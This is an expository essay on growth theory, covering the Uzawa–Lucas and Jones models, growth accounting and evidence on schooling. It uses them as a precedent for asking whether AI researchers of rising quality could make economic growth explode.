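# Human capital accumulation in growth theory as a precedent for rising researcher quality

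## Human capital, ideas and the difference between steady and explosive growth

Economists use growth theory to explain why income per person rises over decades, and why it rises faster in some countries and periods than in others. Since the 1960s, many of its models have included human capital, the productive skill that people build up through schooling, training and practice. Some economists now use the same equations to ask what would happen if AI systems did research and each generation did it better than the last.

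Americans have become more educated and gained better tools for over a century while growth has stayed near 2% a year, an awkward precedent for anyone who expects better AI researchers to raise growth a great deal. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts average schooling in the United States at about 4 years in 1900 and 13 by the end of the century. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), he found that the share of American workers doing research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. Income per person meanwhile grew by about 1.8% a year over 125 years, varying only slightly, from 1.75% between 1870 and 1929 to 1.95% between 1950 and 1994. Jones rounds the figure to 2% over 150 years in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). The journal version of that essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Growth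 Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), adds that many inventions of the period, including better scientific instruments, automated parts of research itself, yet the long-run growth rate apparently did not change.

The contrary expectation goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

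The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good assumes the process can repeat, with the first system building a second and the second a third. Good gives no reason to think that each step will be as large or as quick as the one before. Much of his argument would also apply to people. Schooling improves people's ability to design better schools, yet nobody has seen an explosion of human skill. Economists have still taken the idea seriously. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask under what conditions AI could produce unbounded growth in finite time, and how to reconcile that possibility with the constant growth rates of the twentieth century. Making progress on the question requires separating the researcher's skill from the knowledge that the research produces, because Good's word "intelligence" covers both.

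### Skill, ideas and growth accounting

Lucas (1988), in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, gave human capital a definition exact enough to compute with. Write h for a person's general skill level. One worker with skill 2h does the work of two workers with skill h, and a half-time worker with skill 2h does the work of one full-time worker with skill h. The effective workforce is then the sum of everyone's working hours, each weighted by skill. Three workers with skill 1 and one with skill 2 amount to five if all of them work full time. If the skilled one spends half the day studying, they amount to four. (What the studying does for future skill is the business of Lucas's full model.)

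Applied to research, the same measure gives researcher quality, which is the output per researcher that comes from the researcher's own capability, as distinct from the number of researchers. The definition is most open to attack for assuming that one researcher with skill 2h equals two with skill h, which implies that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. On the standard assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The objection seems right, because some problems can be solved only by people with enough ability. It matters less for comparisons over time, which concern how much more a typical researcher produces than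 a typical predecessor did.

The stock of ideas, A, is an economy's usable knowledge, measured by the productivity it gives. Lucas distinguishes it from human capital, h, by asking what people mean when they call Japan more technologically advanced than China. They mean that particular people in Japan know more of the world's useful knowledge. They cannot mean that the stock itself is larger there, since "'Human knowledge' is just human." What those people know is therefore part of h, while A is the knowledge that anyone could in principle use.

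Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at once without using it up. In Jones's example, giving a million office workers a computer each takes a million computers, but a programmer needs to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Skill is rival, since a surgeon working in one operating theatre can't work in another at the same time. Because ideas are nonrival, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas and on the number of machines per person. Nonrivalry also leads to increasing returns. A firm that builds a second identical factory, with identical machines and equally skilled workers, doubles its output using the design it already has. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles.

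Economists estimate how much each ingredient has mattered by growth accounting, which splits measured growth into the contributions of capital, labour, skill and a remainder credited to productivity. Lucas summarises the figures that Edward Denison compiled for the United States from 1909 to 1957, in the tradition of Robert Solow. Output grew by 2.9% a year, hours worked by 1.3% and the capital stock by 2.4%. Labour received about three-quarters of national income, so its growth gets a weight of 0.75 and capital's a weight of 0.25. Hours then contribute about 1.0 percentage point and capital 0.6, which leaves a remainder of roughly 1.3 points. (Lucas, fitting a model instead of subtracting directly, arrives at 1.05.)

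Those are raw hours, so the remainder includes any improvement in workers' skill. To remove it, an accountant has to convert schooling into h, usually using wages; Jones treats each extra year of schooling as raising a worker's productivity by 5 to 7%. What is left is still an imperfect measure of new ideas, because it also includes changes in how well an economy uses its people and machines, such as the gains when employers stopped keeping women and Black Americans out of jobs they were good at.

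### How researchers and their quality produce ideas

Growth accounting measures how fast A has grown and is silent on where the growth came from. For that, economists use an idea production function, an equation for the flow of new ideas. Jones wrote the version that includes the quality of researchers as well as their number:

change in A = constant × (h^θ × L_A)^λ × A^(1−β)

L_A is the number of researchers. In Jones's original, it includes researchers in every country that contributes to the frontier, because ideas cross borders. The quality weight θ sets how strongly human capital raises effective research input, and at θ = 0 human capital has no effect. The duplication parameter λ is the percentage increase in new ideas when research input at a given time rises by 1%. It is below 1 when researchers working in parallel make the same discoveries.

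Suppose 100 researchers with skill 1 produce 10 units of new ideas a year. If θ and λ both equal 1, doubling either their number or their skill raises output to 20 units. If λ is 0.5 instead, so that efforts overlap heavily, either doubling gives 14.1 units, since 2 to the power 0.5 is 1.41. If λ is 1 and θ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers still gives 20 units, but doubling their skill gives only 14.1. If both are 0.5, doubling skill gives 11.9.

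When only λ is low, the equation discounts a better team for overlap exactly as it discounts a bigger one. This is odd, because a person who thinks twice as well does not duplicate more of a colleague's work as a result. The equation can allow for this, since Jones requires only that θ not be negative. With λ at 0.5 and θ at 2, doubling skill doubles the flow of ideas, while doubling the number of researchers less than doubles it. Much of the disagreement about whether quality is worth more than quantity is therefore a disagreement about the value of θ.

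The last term depends on A, the stock of ideas already found. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of ideas, with A now raised to the power −β. Idea difficulty, β, measures how fast each further percentage gain gets harder. At β = 1, an economy that has doubled its stock of ideas gets half the growth rate from the same research effort. At β = 3, which Jones gives as roughly consistent with aggregate US data if λ is 1, it gets an eighth.

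The long-run effect of the two parameters depends on their ratio, γ = λ/β. This ratio, called returns to research, is the percentage by which A eventually rises when research input rises by 1%. In the equation, ideas grow at an unchanged rate only if research input to the power λ stays proportional to A to the power β, which means A must stay proportional to research input to the power λ/β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling research input eventually raises the stock of ideas by about 26%.

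These symbols keep one meaning from here on, though their meanings vary across the literature. In 2002, Jones wrote φ for what appears above as 1−β, and in 2021 acknowledged going back and forth between the two. Jones's γ also includes a factor for how strongly ideas raise output, which equals 1 when A is measured by the productivity it gives. Lucas uses β for capital's share of income. Tadepalli uses λ and β as here, but writes η for the effect of better AI technology on research done per unit of computing power. Here, η will stand for the percentage rise in human capital that a 1% rise in the stock of ideas causes.

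### Linear, exponential and explosive growth

Whether improvement feeds on itself fast enough to explode is a question about one exponent. Ord sets it out with an equation that applies to any growing quantity x, whether skill, ideas or income:

change in x = k × x^r

At r = 0, x rises by the same amount every year, regardless of its level. At r = 1, the yearly gain is proportional to x, so growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling of x more than doubles the yearly gain, and x becomes infinite at a finite date. The table starts all three cases at x = 1 with k = 0.02, so each initially grows at 2% a year.

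| Year | x at r = 0 | x at r = 1 | x at r = 1.5 | Annual growth rate at r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 4% |
| 75 | 2.50 | 4.48 | 16.0 | 8% |
| 90 | 2.80 | 6.05 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 2.98 | 7.24 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | 3.00 | 7.39 | infinite | – |

The cases are hard to tell apart for the first 25 years, at the end of which the explosive path is only 8% above the exponential one. Their growth rates distinguish them better. When r = 0, the rate falls from 2% to 0.7% by year 100, and when r = 1, it stays at 2%. Growth is steady if its percentage rate is constant and explosive if that rate keeps rising.

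If American income per person had followed the last path from 1870, it would have become infinite in 1970. A smaller exponent is harder to rule out by eye. At r = 1.1, income becomes infinite after 500 years, and after 150 years the growth rate has risen only to 2.9%.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes x will become infinite, and treats the date when it does so in the equation as a sign that some limit left out of the equation must take over first. Ord also shows that growth can be explosive in the sense used here without x becoming infinite at any date. If each round of improvement takes some minimum time before its product can start the next round (Ord calls this the generation time), x stays finite however large the gain per round.

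Steady growth also comes in two kinds, which look the same on a chart of past income. On a balanced growth path, everything grows at a constant rate that can last for ever. Growth is also constant on what Jones calls a constant growth path, but it cannot last because it depends on a rising share of time or labour, which must eventually stop rising. Jones gives the example of an economy that invests a larger fraction of its income every year. Its income can grow at a steady rate for decades, but the fraction cannot exceed 100%.

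The idea production function is a case of Ord's equation. If the number and skill of researchers are fixed, r equals 1−β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so the percentage growth rate of ideas declines. Research input has to grow to sustain that rate. Good's argument is, in effect, that research input would grow if the researchers were machines, because the ideas would improve the researchers.

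In the 2021 survey, Jones also asks whether growth in the quality of researchers could replace growth in their number if that number stayed constant. Arithmetically, it could. With θ = 1 and γ = 1/3, if skill grew by 3% a year forever, the stock of ideas would grow by 1% a year. But whether skill can keep growing at that rate depends on another exponent, the power to which current skill is raised in the equation for its own growth.

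## The view that human capital drives growth: the Uzawa–Lucas model

Suppose the exponent on existing skill, ζ, equals exactly 1. The same effort at learning then raises skill by the same percentage, whatever people's starting level. Skill can grow at a constant rate for as long as people keep studying, and income can grow with it. The economist Hirofumi Uzawa put this assumption into a growth model in *Optimum Technical Change in an Aggregative Model of Economic Growth* (1965), and Lucas revived and altered the model in 1988. In the Uzawa–Lucas model, as it is now known, rising skill keeps an economy growing without new technology.

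### The case for starting from what people know

Lucas started from the gap between countries, using World Bank figures for 1960 to 1980 in which income per person grew by 1.4% a year in India and 7.0% in South Korea. At those rates, incomes double every 50 years in India and every 10 in South Korea, so an Indian would be about twice as well off as their grandparent and a Korean about 32 times as well off.

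Solow's growth theory, then the standard account, does not explain gaps like these well. In the theory, income per person rises in the long run only because technology improves, at a rate taken as given. If every country can use the same technology, poor countries should catch up quickly, because capital is scarce there and should earn more. Lucas asked why a firm that profits by moving a textile mill from New England to South Carolina does not profit even more by moving it to Mexico. Some capital flows to poor countries, but far less than the theory implies. Little flowed even in the colonial era, when European rule removed much of the political risk that people usually blame for the shortfall.

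An economist can keep the theory by assuming that technology differs between countries. But if useful knowledge is common to all, as Lucas argued in comparing Japan with China, the difference must lie in how much of it people in each country have learned. Learning takes time that people could have spent earning, and they decide how much of that time to give up. A theory that explains the gaps between countries should therefore include that decision, which is missing from a model where technology rises at a rate set outside the model.

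This view is persuasive about why some countries are richer than others, but less so about growth in the leading economies, where somebody has to discover what everyone else then learns. Lucas partly conceded this, accepting that a new mathematical result that immediately becomes common property counts as technology rather than skill.

### Uzawa's teachers and Lucas's students

Uzawa divided an economy into a goods sector and an education sector. The efficiency of labour grows at a rate that depends on the share of workers employed in education. Raising that share brings diminishing returns, but the level of efficiency already reached does not slow further growth. The model attracted Lucas because income per person keeps growing in it without any outside source of technical progress.

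Sasakura (2022), in *How Uzawa differs from Lucas*, finds important differences between the two models, which economists usually treat as one. In Uzawa's model, people choose between jobs in production and jobs in education, while in Lucas's they choose between working and leaving work to go to school. Sasakura (2023), in *Optimal Schooling for Economic Growth*, therefore describes the people outside production as teachers in Uzawa's model and students in Lucas's.

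Lucas also changed the assumption about preferences. Uzawa had assumed that an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to people however much they already have. Such people would postpone consumption forever if skill could grow faster than they discount the future, so Uzawa's model works only if the maximum growth rate of skill is below the discount rate minus the population growth rate. In Lucas's model, people prefer to spread their consumption more evenly over time, and the maximum growth rate of skill has to be above that level, or nobody would study. Sasakura concludes that the two models cannot describe the same economy. Lucas also added a benefit that people get from the skill of those around them.

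### How the model works

Total output in Lucas's model is:

output = A × K^α × (u × h × N)^(1−α) × (average h)^ε

K is physical capital and N the number of workers. Each worker has skill h and spends a share u of the available time producing, so u × h × N is the effective workforce in production. Capital's share of income is α. The last term is the external effect of skill. If average skill rises by 1%, everyone becomes more productive and output rises by ε%, on top of what the workers' own skill adds. The stock of ideas, A, stays constant throughout. (Lucas writes β for α, γ for ε, and δ for the B that appears next.)

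People spend the remaining share of their time, 1−u, studying:

growth rate of h = B × (1−u)

B measures how effective study is. It equals the rate at which skill would grow if people spent all their time studying. If B is 0.05, people who spend 20% of their time studying raise their skill by 1% a year. When their skill is 1, that adds 0.01 a year. After about 70 years their skill reaches 2, and the same study time adds 0.02 a year.

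Lucas also shows why the result fails with a lower exponent. With ζ at 0.5, quadrupling skill halves the percentage growth that full-time study can achieve. As skill rises, its growth rate falls towards zero no matter how much people study, and long-run growth again depends on new technology.

Physical capital runs into diminishing returns if it grows alone, because each extra machine adds less when the workforce stays the same. In Lucas's model, the workforce becomes more skilled as machines accumulate. Without an external effect, doubling both capital and skill doubles output, so the return on a new machine never falls. Sergio Rebelo generalised this principle in 1991. *The Lucas Growth Model*, a set of lecture notes from Johns Hopkins University, summarises it as the requirement that endless growth needs some factor, or combination of factors, that people can accumulate indefinitely without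 diminishing returns. In Lucas's model, capital and skill together are such a combination.

The model has a balanced growth path, on which people divide their time in fixed proportions and save a fixed share of income. Income per person then grows at a constant multiple of the growth rate of skill:

growth of income per person = growth of h × (1−α+ε)/(1−α)

Income and skill grow at the same rate when ε is zero, and income grows faster when ε is positive. The extra output also leads to more capital, which raises output further, so income growth exceeds skill growth by ε/(1−α) times the growth rate of skill, rather than ε times.

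An hour of study costs an hour's wages now but raises the wage for every hour worked later. People therefore study more when study is more effective and when they are more patient. They don't take into account the benefit to others, so they study less than would be best for society as a whole.

If people study more, growth rises permanently, which Lucas calls a growth effect. In Solow's theory, a country that starts saving a larger share of its income becomes richer, but its growth rate eventually returns to where it was. Lucas calls this a level effect. If B is 0.05 and there is no external effect, raising study from 18% to 28% of people's time permanently raises skill growth from 0.9% to 1.4% a year. Time spent in production falls by an eighth, but if capital keeps pace with output, faster growth makes up the loss in about 26 years, and the gain keeps widening after that.

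Even so, skill in the model can't grow faster than B, because nobody can study more than 100% of the time. With B at 5% a year, skill would double about every 14 years if everyone studied full time and produced nothing. The model also largely assumes steady growth, since it follows from setting ζ at exactly 1. A value slightly above 1 would make growth explosive.

People learn fast when young, then more slowly, and eventually stop, which looks like diminishing returns and casts doubt on the assumption that ζ = 1. Lucas replies that older people have fewer years left to use what they learn, so they would spend less time learning even if it got no harder. He cites Sherwin Rosen's 1976 finding that earnings over a working life are consistent with ζ = 1. Gregory Mankiw's objection, which the Johns Hopkins notes also report, is harder to answer. Lives are finite, so there is a limit to how much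 one person can learn, and extra years of schooling can only postpone the end of growth. For growth to continue, Lucas's model needs each generation to begin with skill proportional to what its elders reached, and whether that happens is a separate question about teaching and inheritance.

### Fitting the model to the United States

Lucas fitted the model to Denison's figures for 1909 to 1957, adding Denison's estimate that skill grew by 0.9% a year. Denison based that estimate mainly on changes in the workforce's education and on the earnings gap between more and less educated workers. The average growth rate of output and capital, minus growth in hours, gives growth per person of 1.4% a year. Americans saved about 10% of net income.

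Income per person grew 1.56 times as fast as skill, which, with α at 0.25, implies an external effect ε of 0.417. To find B, Lucas assumed that people invest in both machines and skill only if both earn the same return. The figures for saving and capital's share imply that capital earned 6.75% a year, which puts B at about 0.05. Skill growth of 0.9% then takes 18% of people's time, leaving 82% for production.

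Lucas also calculated what the best growth rate would be if people took the external effect into account. The answer depends on σ, which measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time and cannot be determined from the data.

| | Growth of skill | Share of time in production | Growth of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted US economy | 0.9% | 82% | 1.4% |
| Efficient, σ = 1 | 2.4% | 52% | 3.7% |
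| Efficient, σ = 2 | 1.6% | 68% | 2.5% |
| Efficient, σ = 3 | 1.4% | 72% | 2.2% |

At σ = 1, Americans should have put nearly three times as much effort into learning as they did, and growth would have been more than two percentage points higher. Lucas drew almost no policy conclusions from this, because Solow's model, in which people already save and invest efficiently, fits the same data equally well.

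Lucas's value of 0.417 for ε, the external effect, also calls for caution. In Solow's model, technology accounts for 1.05 points of annual output growth. Skill growth of 0.9% directly explains 0.675 of those points (at labour's weight of 0.75), leaving 0.375. The external effect contributes 0.417 times 0.9%, or 0.375, so Lucas assigned the whole remainder to spillovers between people. If new ideas were responsible for any of it, ε must be smaller.

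Lucas also fitted the model with no external effect. Skill then has to grow by 1.4% a year, which requires people to spend 28% of their time building it. Schooling accounts for 0.9 percentage points of that growth, and the other 0.5 has to come from elsewhere, such as training on the job.

Lucas thought learning at work was at least as important as schooling, and a second model in the same paper relies on it entirely. In this model, workers become more skilled at making a product by making it. Some products offer more to learn than others, so countries that specialise in different goods can grow at different rates for ever, which the first model does not allow. But learning on any one product diminishes over time. For growth to continue, Lucas has to assume that workers carry over some skill from old products to new ones and that firms keep introducing new products, which comes close to making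 new ideas a source of growth again.

### How much people gain from one another's skill

Lucas did not know whether an external effect of 0.4 was consistent with other evidence. The best reason to expect a large effect came from the writer Jane Jacobs, whose *The Economy of Cities* (1969) describes how people in the same trade learn from each other. Land is much cheaper outside cities, yet firms pay high rents in Manhattan and central Chicago, and Lucas could see little reason to do so except to be near other people. Migration is also consistent with an external effect. On the model's balanced growth path, workers of a given skill would earn the same in rich and poor countries if there were no such effect. The effect makes their wages higher in rich countries, which gives them a reason to move there.

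Later estimates are mostly well below Lucas's figure. In *Estimating Aggregate Human Capital Externalities*, Guo, Roys and Seshadri (2026) find that a 1% rise in an economy's average human capital raises a typical firm's productivity by 0.121%. Their method, described in an earlier draft (Guo, Roys and Seshadri, 2018), uses American compulsory schooling laws that made some generations stay at school longer. If skill has no external effect, such a law should raise the wages of only the people it kept in school. They looked at white men in their forties in the 1960, 1970 and 1980 censuses, and at laws that had applied to other workers in the same state. An extra year of average schooling in a state raised individual wages by 6 to 8%. Some of that rise comes from people acquiring more skill once skill pays better, so they fitted a full model of learning and work to separate the effects.

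Guo and colleagues use a production function of the same form as Lucas's, so their estimate of 0.121 is directly comparable with his 0.417. With their estimate in Lucas's formula, and skill still growing by 0.9% a year, income grows by about 1.05% a year, compared with 1.4% in Denison's data. About a quarter of growth then needs another explanation. The comparison is slightly unfair to Lucas, because Guo and colleagues compare states with one another and so miss any benefit that reaches all states equally.

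Other researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. According to the survey in the 2018 draft, James Rauch found external effects of 3 to 5% in 1993, while Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist, who also used schooling laws, found very little in 2001. Alcalá and Mahnic's *How Large are Aggregate Human-Capital Externalities?* (2018) puts them at 1 to 5%. *Human Capital and Externalities in Cities* finds that an extra year of average schooling raises a city's labour productivity by 8 to 11%, but finds no external effect using three methods. *Local Human Capital Spillovers* uses Toronto tax records for 2001 to 2018 and finds an average elasticity of only 0.025 between neighbours living within 75 metres of each other, though that leaves out whatever people learn from colleagues.

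Part of the disagreement arises because spillovers are hard to infer from wages. When more graduates arrive in a city, workers without degrees become relatively scarce and their wages can rise, even if nobody has learned from anyone else. *Identifying Human Capital* shows that the usual wage-based method can therefore find an external effect where none exists. Guo and colleagues answer that schooling laws mainly affect people who would otherwise have left before finishing high school, so the bias in their study would make their estimate too low.

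Growth in Lucas's model would continue even if the external effect were small, because skill grows at the same rate for a given amount of study whatever the value of ε. But a small effect would weaken the claim that human capital explains nearly all of American growth, and with it the case for far more study.

Lucas's later work put more emphasis on learning from other people. In *Ideas and Growth* (2009), and with Benjamin Moll in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014), people become more productive by meeting others who have better ideas. In the 2014 model, people also choose how much working time to give up to learn this way. Growth can continue forever in that model only because it starts with an unlimited range of ideas, so someone always has a better one to pass on. The model explains how knowledge spreads, but not where the best ideas come from.

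### Why more schooling did not bring faster growth

If more study permanently raises the growth rate, American growth should have accelerated during the twentieth century. In 1940, fewer than 25% of American adults had finished high school and about 5% had completed four years of college. Jones reports that by 1993 those shares had risen to over 80% and over 20%, while growth stayed near 1.8% a year.

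Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, had already turned this objection into a test for any theory in which a lasting change in some variable permanently changes growth. Under such a theory, if growth has not changed, either the variable has not changed much or something else has cancelled its effect. Jones fitted a constant growth rate to American income per person between 1880 and 1929 and used it to forecast income in 1987. The forecast was only about 5% too high. Yet the average schooling of Americans aged 25 and over rose from 9.3 years in 1950 to 12.6 in 1986, and education spending rose from 4.8% of national product in 1959 to 6.8% in 1986.

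If the share of time people spend studying had risen from 18% to about 24% after 1950, in proportion to average schooling, then by Lucas's own numbers annual growth should have risen from 1.4% to about 1.9%.

A defender can reply that Jones's data can't rule out a half-point increase in growth. Average growth was only 0.1 percentage points higher in 1950–1987 than in 1880–1929, but growth varies so much from year to year that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. This criticism of the statistics is fair, and Jones acknowledges the imprecision, but it explains the level of income less well. An extra half-point of growth from 1950 would have added about a fifth to income by 1987, but actual income that year was slightly below the old trend.

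Perhaps something else slowed growth by the same amount. Jones thinks that would take an astonishing coincidence, but Grossman, Helpman and colleagues argue in *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* that it need not. Machines keep getting cheaper, which would normally prevent balanced growth when firms cannot easily substitute machines for workers. In their model, growth can still settle at a constant rate if people respond by getting more schooling and machines complement schooling more than they complement raw labour. This makes rising schooling compatible with steady growth, but it doesn't support the claim that schooling is the source of growth, because the source in their model is technological progress.

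Jones's formal tests also count less against Lucas's model than against others. One set concerns AK models, such as Rebelo's, in which output is proportional to a broad stock of capital that includes skill. People in these models build up skill by investing output, as they do machines, so growth should rise and fall with the investment rate. Jones found that a permanent increase in investment raised growth for only eight to ten years. But skill in Lucas's model comes from time spent studying, so a test based on spending on machines does not directly refute it. *A panel Granger-causality test of endogenous vs. exogenous growth* (Hartwig, 2009) examined 20 rich countries and likewise found that physical capital fits Solow's theory better than AK models, but the evidence on human capital did not fit this pattern.

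Another defence of Lucas's model is that schooling may have replaced other kinds of learning, leaving total study time, and therefore growth, unchanged. The model counts all the time people spend learning instead of producing as study, and young Americans in 1900 who were not at school could learn farming or a trade. Checking whether schooling replaced this learning would require a record of how much time people spent learning at work a century ago. Accepting this defence also means accepting that the great expansion of schooling did nothing to raise the growth rate.

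Evidence from other countries also offers the model little support. Benhabib and Spiegel's *The role of human capital in economic development* (1994) finds that human capital does not significantly explain differences in growth between countries when it is treated as an ordinary input like machines and labour. It does help explain them when a country's level of human capital is allowed to affect how fast its productivity grows. This suggests that skill matters for growth through what skilled people do with technology. Jones also attributes American growth mainly to technology, and in his explanation each rise in schooling raises growth only temporarily.

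## The view that ideas drive growth and schooling raises it only for a time

In the Uzawa–Lucas model, the share of time people spend studying determines how fast their skill grows, whereas in Jones's 2002 model it determines their level of skill. People who stay at school longer are more productive, but their skill doesn't keep rising afterwards, so an extra year of schooling raises a country's income only once. Lasting growth has to come from new ideas, and the supply of ideas ultimately depends on how many people are available to look for them. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory because research inside the model produces the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

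### What a year of schooling does to income

Jones's equation for skill is:

h = e^(0.07 × years of schooling)

Jacob Mincer and other labour economists estimated from wages that each extra year of schooling raises a person's skill by about 7%. If someone with no schooling has a skill of 1, someone with 4 years has 1.32 and someone with 13 years has 2.48. On this measure, the rise in average schooling between 1900 and the end of the century made American workers almost 1.9 times as productive.

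Under this equation, skill can grow at a constant rate only if schooling keeps increasing. For skill to grow by 1% a year, the time people spend in school would have to rise by one year every seven years. If it started at 13 years, it would reach 63 years after three and a half centuries.

Income depends on skill and on three other things:

income per worker = (capital/output)^(α/(1−α)) × share of workers producing goods × h × A

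As before, α is capital's share of income, which Jones sets at one-third. If the ratio of capital to output stays the same, a 1% rise in either skill or the stock of ideas raises income by 1%.

### Why long-run growth equals γ times population growth

On a balanced growth path, all growth rates must be able to last for ever. Nobody can spend more than a lifetime at school, and no more than 100% of workers can produce goods. Those two terms must therefore be constant, and so must the ratio of capital to output. Income per worker then grows at the same rate as A. For that rate to be constant, A has to stay proportional to research input raised to the power γ, so it grows γ times as fast as research input:

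growth rate of A = γ × (θ × growth rate of h + growth rate of L_A)

Skill is constant, so its growth rate is zero. The share of people doing research is also constant, so the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, n. This leaves:

long-run growth rate of income per worker = γ × n

If γ is one-third and the population grows by 1% a year, income per worker grows by about 0.33% a year.

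Schooling makes workers produce more and researchers find more ideas, but each gain is a fixed proportion, so neither changes the long-run growth rate. In the 2021 survey, Jones imagines researchers who always get 20 years of education. That might double the quality-adjusted number of researchers at every date, but the number would grow no faster than before. The stock of ideas would end up higher, but its growth rate would return to γn.

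This view depends on β being above zero. If β were zero, any permanent increase in research input would raise the growth rate permanently, and it would be very hard to explain why growth has stayed at 2% while the number of researchers has risen so much. Jones's best evidence against β = 0 comes from work with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a steady growth rate of 35% a year, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If β were zero (and λ were 1), the growth rate would have risen 18-fold too. They estimate β at about 0.2 for chips and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields.

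Because ideas cross borders, n is the population growth of all the countries that produce them. This helps Jones answer the objection that countries with fast population growth tend to have slow growth in income per person. A country gets no special benefit from its own population growth, but it has to equip more new workers with machines, which leaves it with less capital relative to output.

A fairer complaint is that Jones criticises Lucas for needing an exponent of exactly 1, but Jones's own model relies on the same exponent. Its population grows by a constant percentage, so the yearly increase is exactly proportional to the number of people already alive. Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, and that reproduction is proportional by nature, as when one cell becomes two, then four, then eight. This is a good defence of the model as an account of the past, but it is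 less reassuring about the future because people choose how many children to have. In high-income countries, women were having 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020, below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population from shrinking.

If the number of researchers declines, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3, ideas are growing by 1% a year, and the number of researchers starts falling by 1% a year. By Jones's formula, the stock of ideas would level off at 59% above its starting level.

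### Constant growth on a path that cannot last

A long-run rate of a third of a percent looks absurd next to the American record. Jones's explanation is that the United States has been on a constant growth path, not a balanced one. A single rise in schooling raises income once, but a series of equal rises, one after another, adds the same amount to growth every year. Research works similarly. When the share of workers doing research goes up, ideas grow faster for a while, until the increasing difficulty of finding them slows growth down again. If the share keeps rising by the same percentage, each increase makes up for the fading effect of earlier ones. Growth then stays constant at a rate above γn:

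growth of income per worker = effects of capital and reallocation + 0.07 × yearly rise in schooling + γ × (growth of the research share + growth of the labour force)

Jones applied this to American output per hour from 1950 to 1993. Average schooling among people aged 25 and over rose by 0.09 years annually, or about four years in all. Jones measured research by counting scientists and engineers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom, and assumed that their quality had not changed. Their number grew by 4.8% a year, of which 1.2 percentage points came from a growing labour force and 3.6 from a rising share of workers in research.

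| Source of growth, 1950–1993 | Percentage points a year | Can it continue for ever? |
|---|---|---|
| Rising schooling | 0.63 | No |
| Rising share of workers in research | 0.97 | No |
| Growth of the labour force | 0.32 | Yes, if population keeps growing |
| Capital | 0.09 | No |
| Workers moving from production to research | −0.01 | No |
| Total | 2.00 | |

Schooling and the research share together account for 80% of growth. If both stop rising, only the labour force's contribution remains, about 0.3% a year.

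These numbers depend on γ, which Jones did not observe. Schooling, capital and reallocation leave 1.29 points of growth for ideas to explain. Research input grew by 4.83% a year, and multiplying that rate by a γ of 0.268 gives the 1.29 points. The method therefore credits research with all the growth that nothing else in the model explains, much as Lucas credited the remainder to spillovers between people.

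Jones also estimated γ statistically, got values from 0.05 to about one-third, and treated the agreement as a check. The check is weak because the statistical estimates come mostly from the same two upward trends, in productivity and in the number of researchers, and two trends rising together cannot show that one caused the other.

The main conclusion survives some large errors. If a quarter of growth came from causes outside the model, schooling and the research share would still explain at least 60% of growth. If the true research share grew only half as fast as the measured one, γ would be 0.43 and the labour force would account for 25% of growth instead of 16%. Such an error is plausible, because firms have made research more formal over time, which may exaggerate the increase. The official definition is also narrow, covering only science and engineering that requires the equivalent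 of a four-year degree, so it probably left out the early work of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates.

### How fast growth would fade

In Jones's model, schooling's contribution to growth ends as soon as schooling stops rising, which Jones admits is an oversimplification. Growth in ideas slows more gradually. When the research share stops rising, the existing researchers keep finding ideas at close to the old rate, but each further percentage gain is harder than the last, and research input now grows only as fast as the population.

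Jones calculated how long the growth rate of ideas would take to fall halfway from 1.46% a year to its long-run level if the population grew by 1% a year.

| | γ = 0.33 | γ = 0.20 | γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 21 years | 13 years | 3 years |
| λ = 0.5 | 41 years | 26 years | 7 years |
| λ = 0.25 | 82 years | 51 years | 14 years |

With γ at 0.20 and λ at 0.5, growth in ideas would fall from 1.46% to 0.83% in 26 years, and eventually to 0.2%. For a given γ, a higher λ means a higher β, so finding ideas gets harder more quickly and growth fades sooner. The effect on income builds slowly. With γ still at 0.20, productivity fifty years after the research share stopped rising would be 17% below its old trend if λ were 0.25 and 32% below if λ were 1.

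The two temporary forces may also end at different times. Less than 1% of workers in these countries did research, so the research share could rise for a long time. At 3.63% a year, it would take about 127 years to go from 1% to 100%. Schooling is much closer to its limit. Americans born in the 1880s got about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s got almost 14, but the number has since levelled off. If schooling stayed flat and everything else in the 1950–1993 table continued, growth would be about 1.4% a year, well below 2% but far above 0.3%.

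### Later versions of the accounting

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) extended the calculation to 2007 and replaced average years of schooling with a broader index of labour quality. The index grew more slowly, which reduced the contribution of human capital. More growth was therefore attributed to research, and γ rose to 0.38.

The 2021 survey has a rougher calculation, for income per person rather than output per hour. Jones separated out two changes that the earlier versions had omitted or counted under ideas. More people took jobs, mainly because women entered the workforce, and the economy made better use of its people as discrimination declined. Jones assigned 0.3 points to this better use of people but called the figure very uncertain, partly because other research suggests that American manufacturing became less efficient at allocating its resources.

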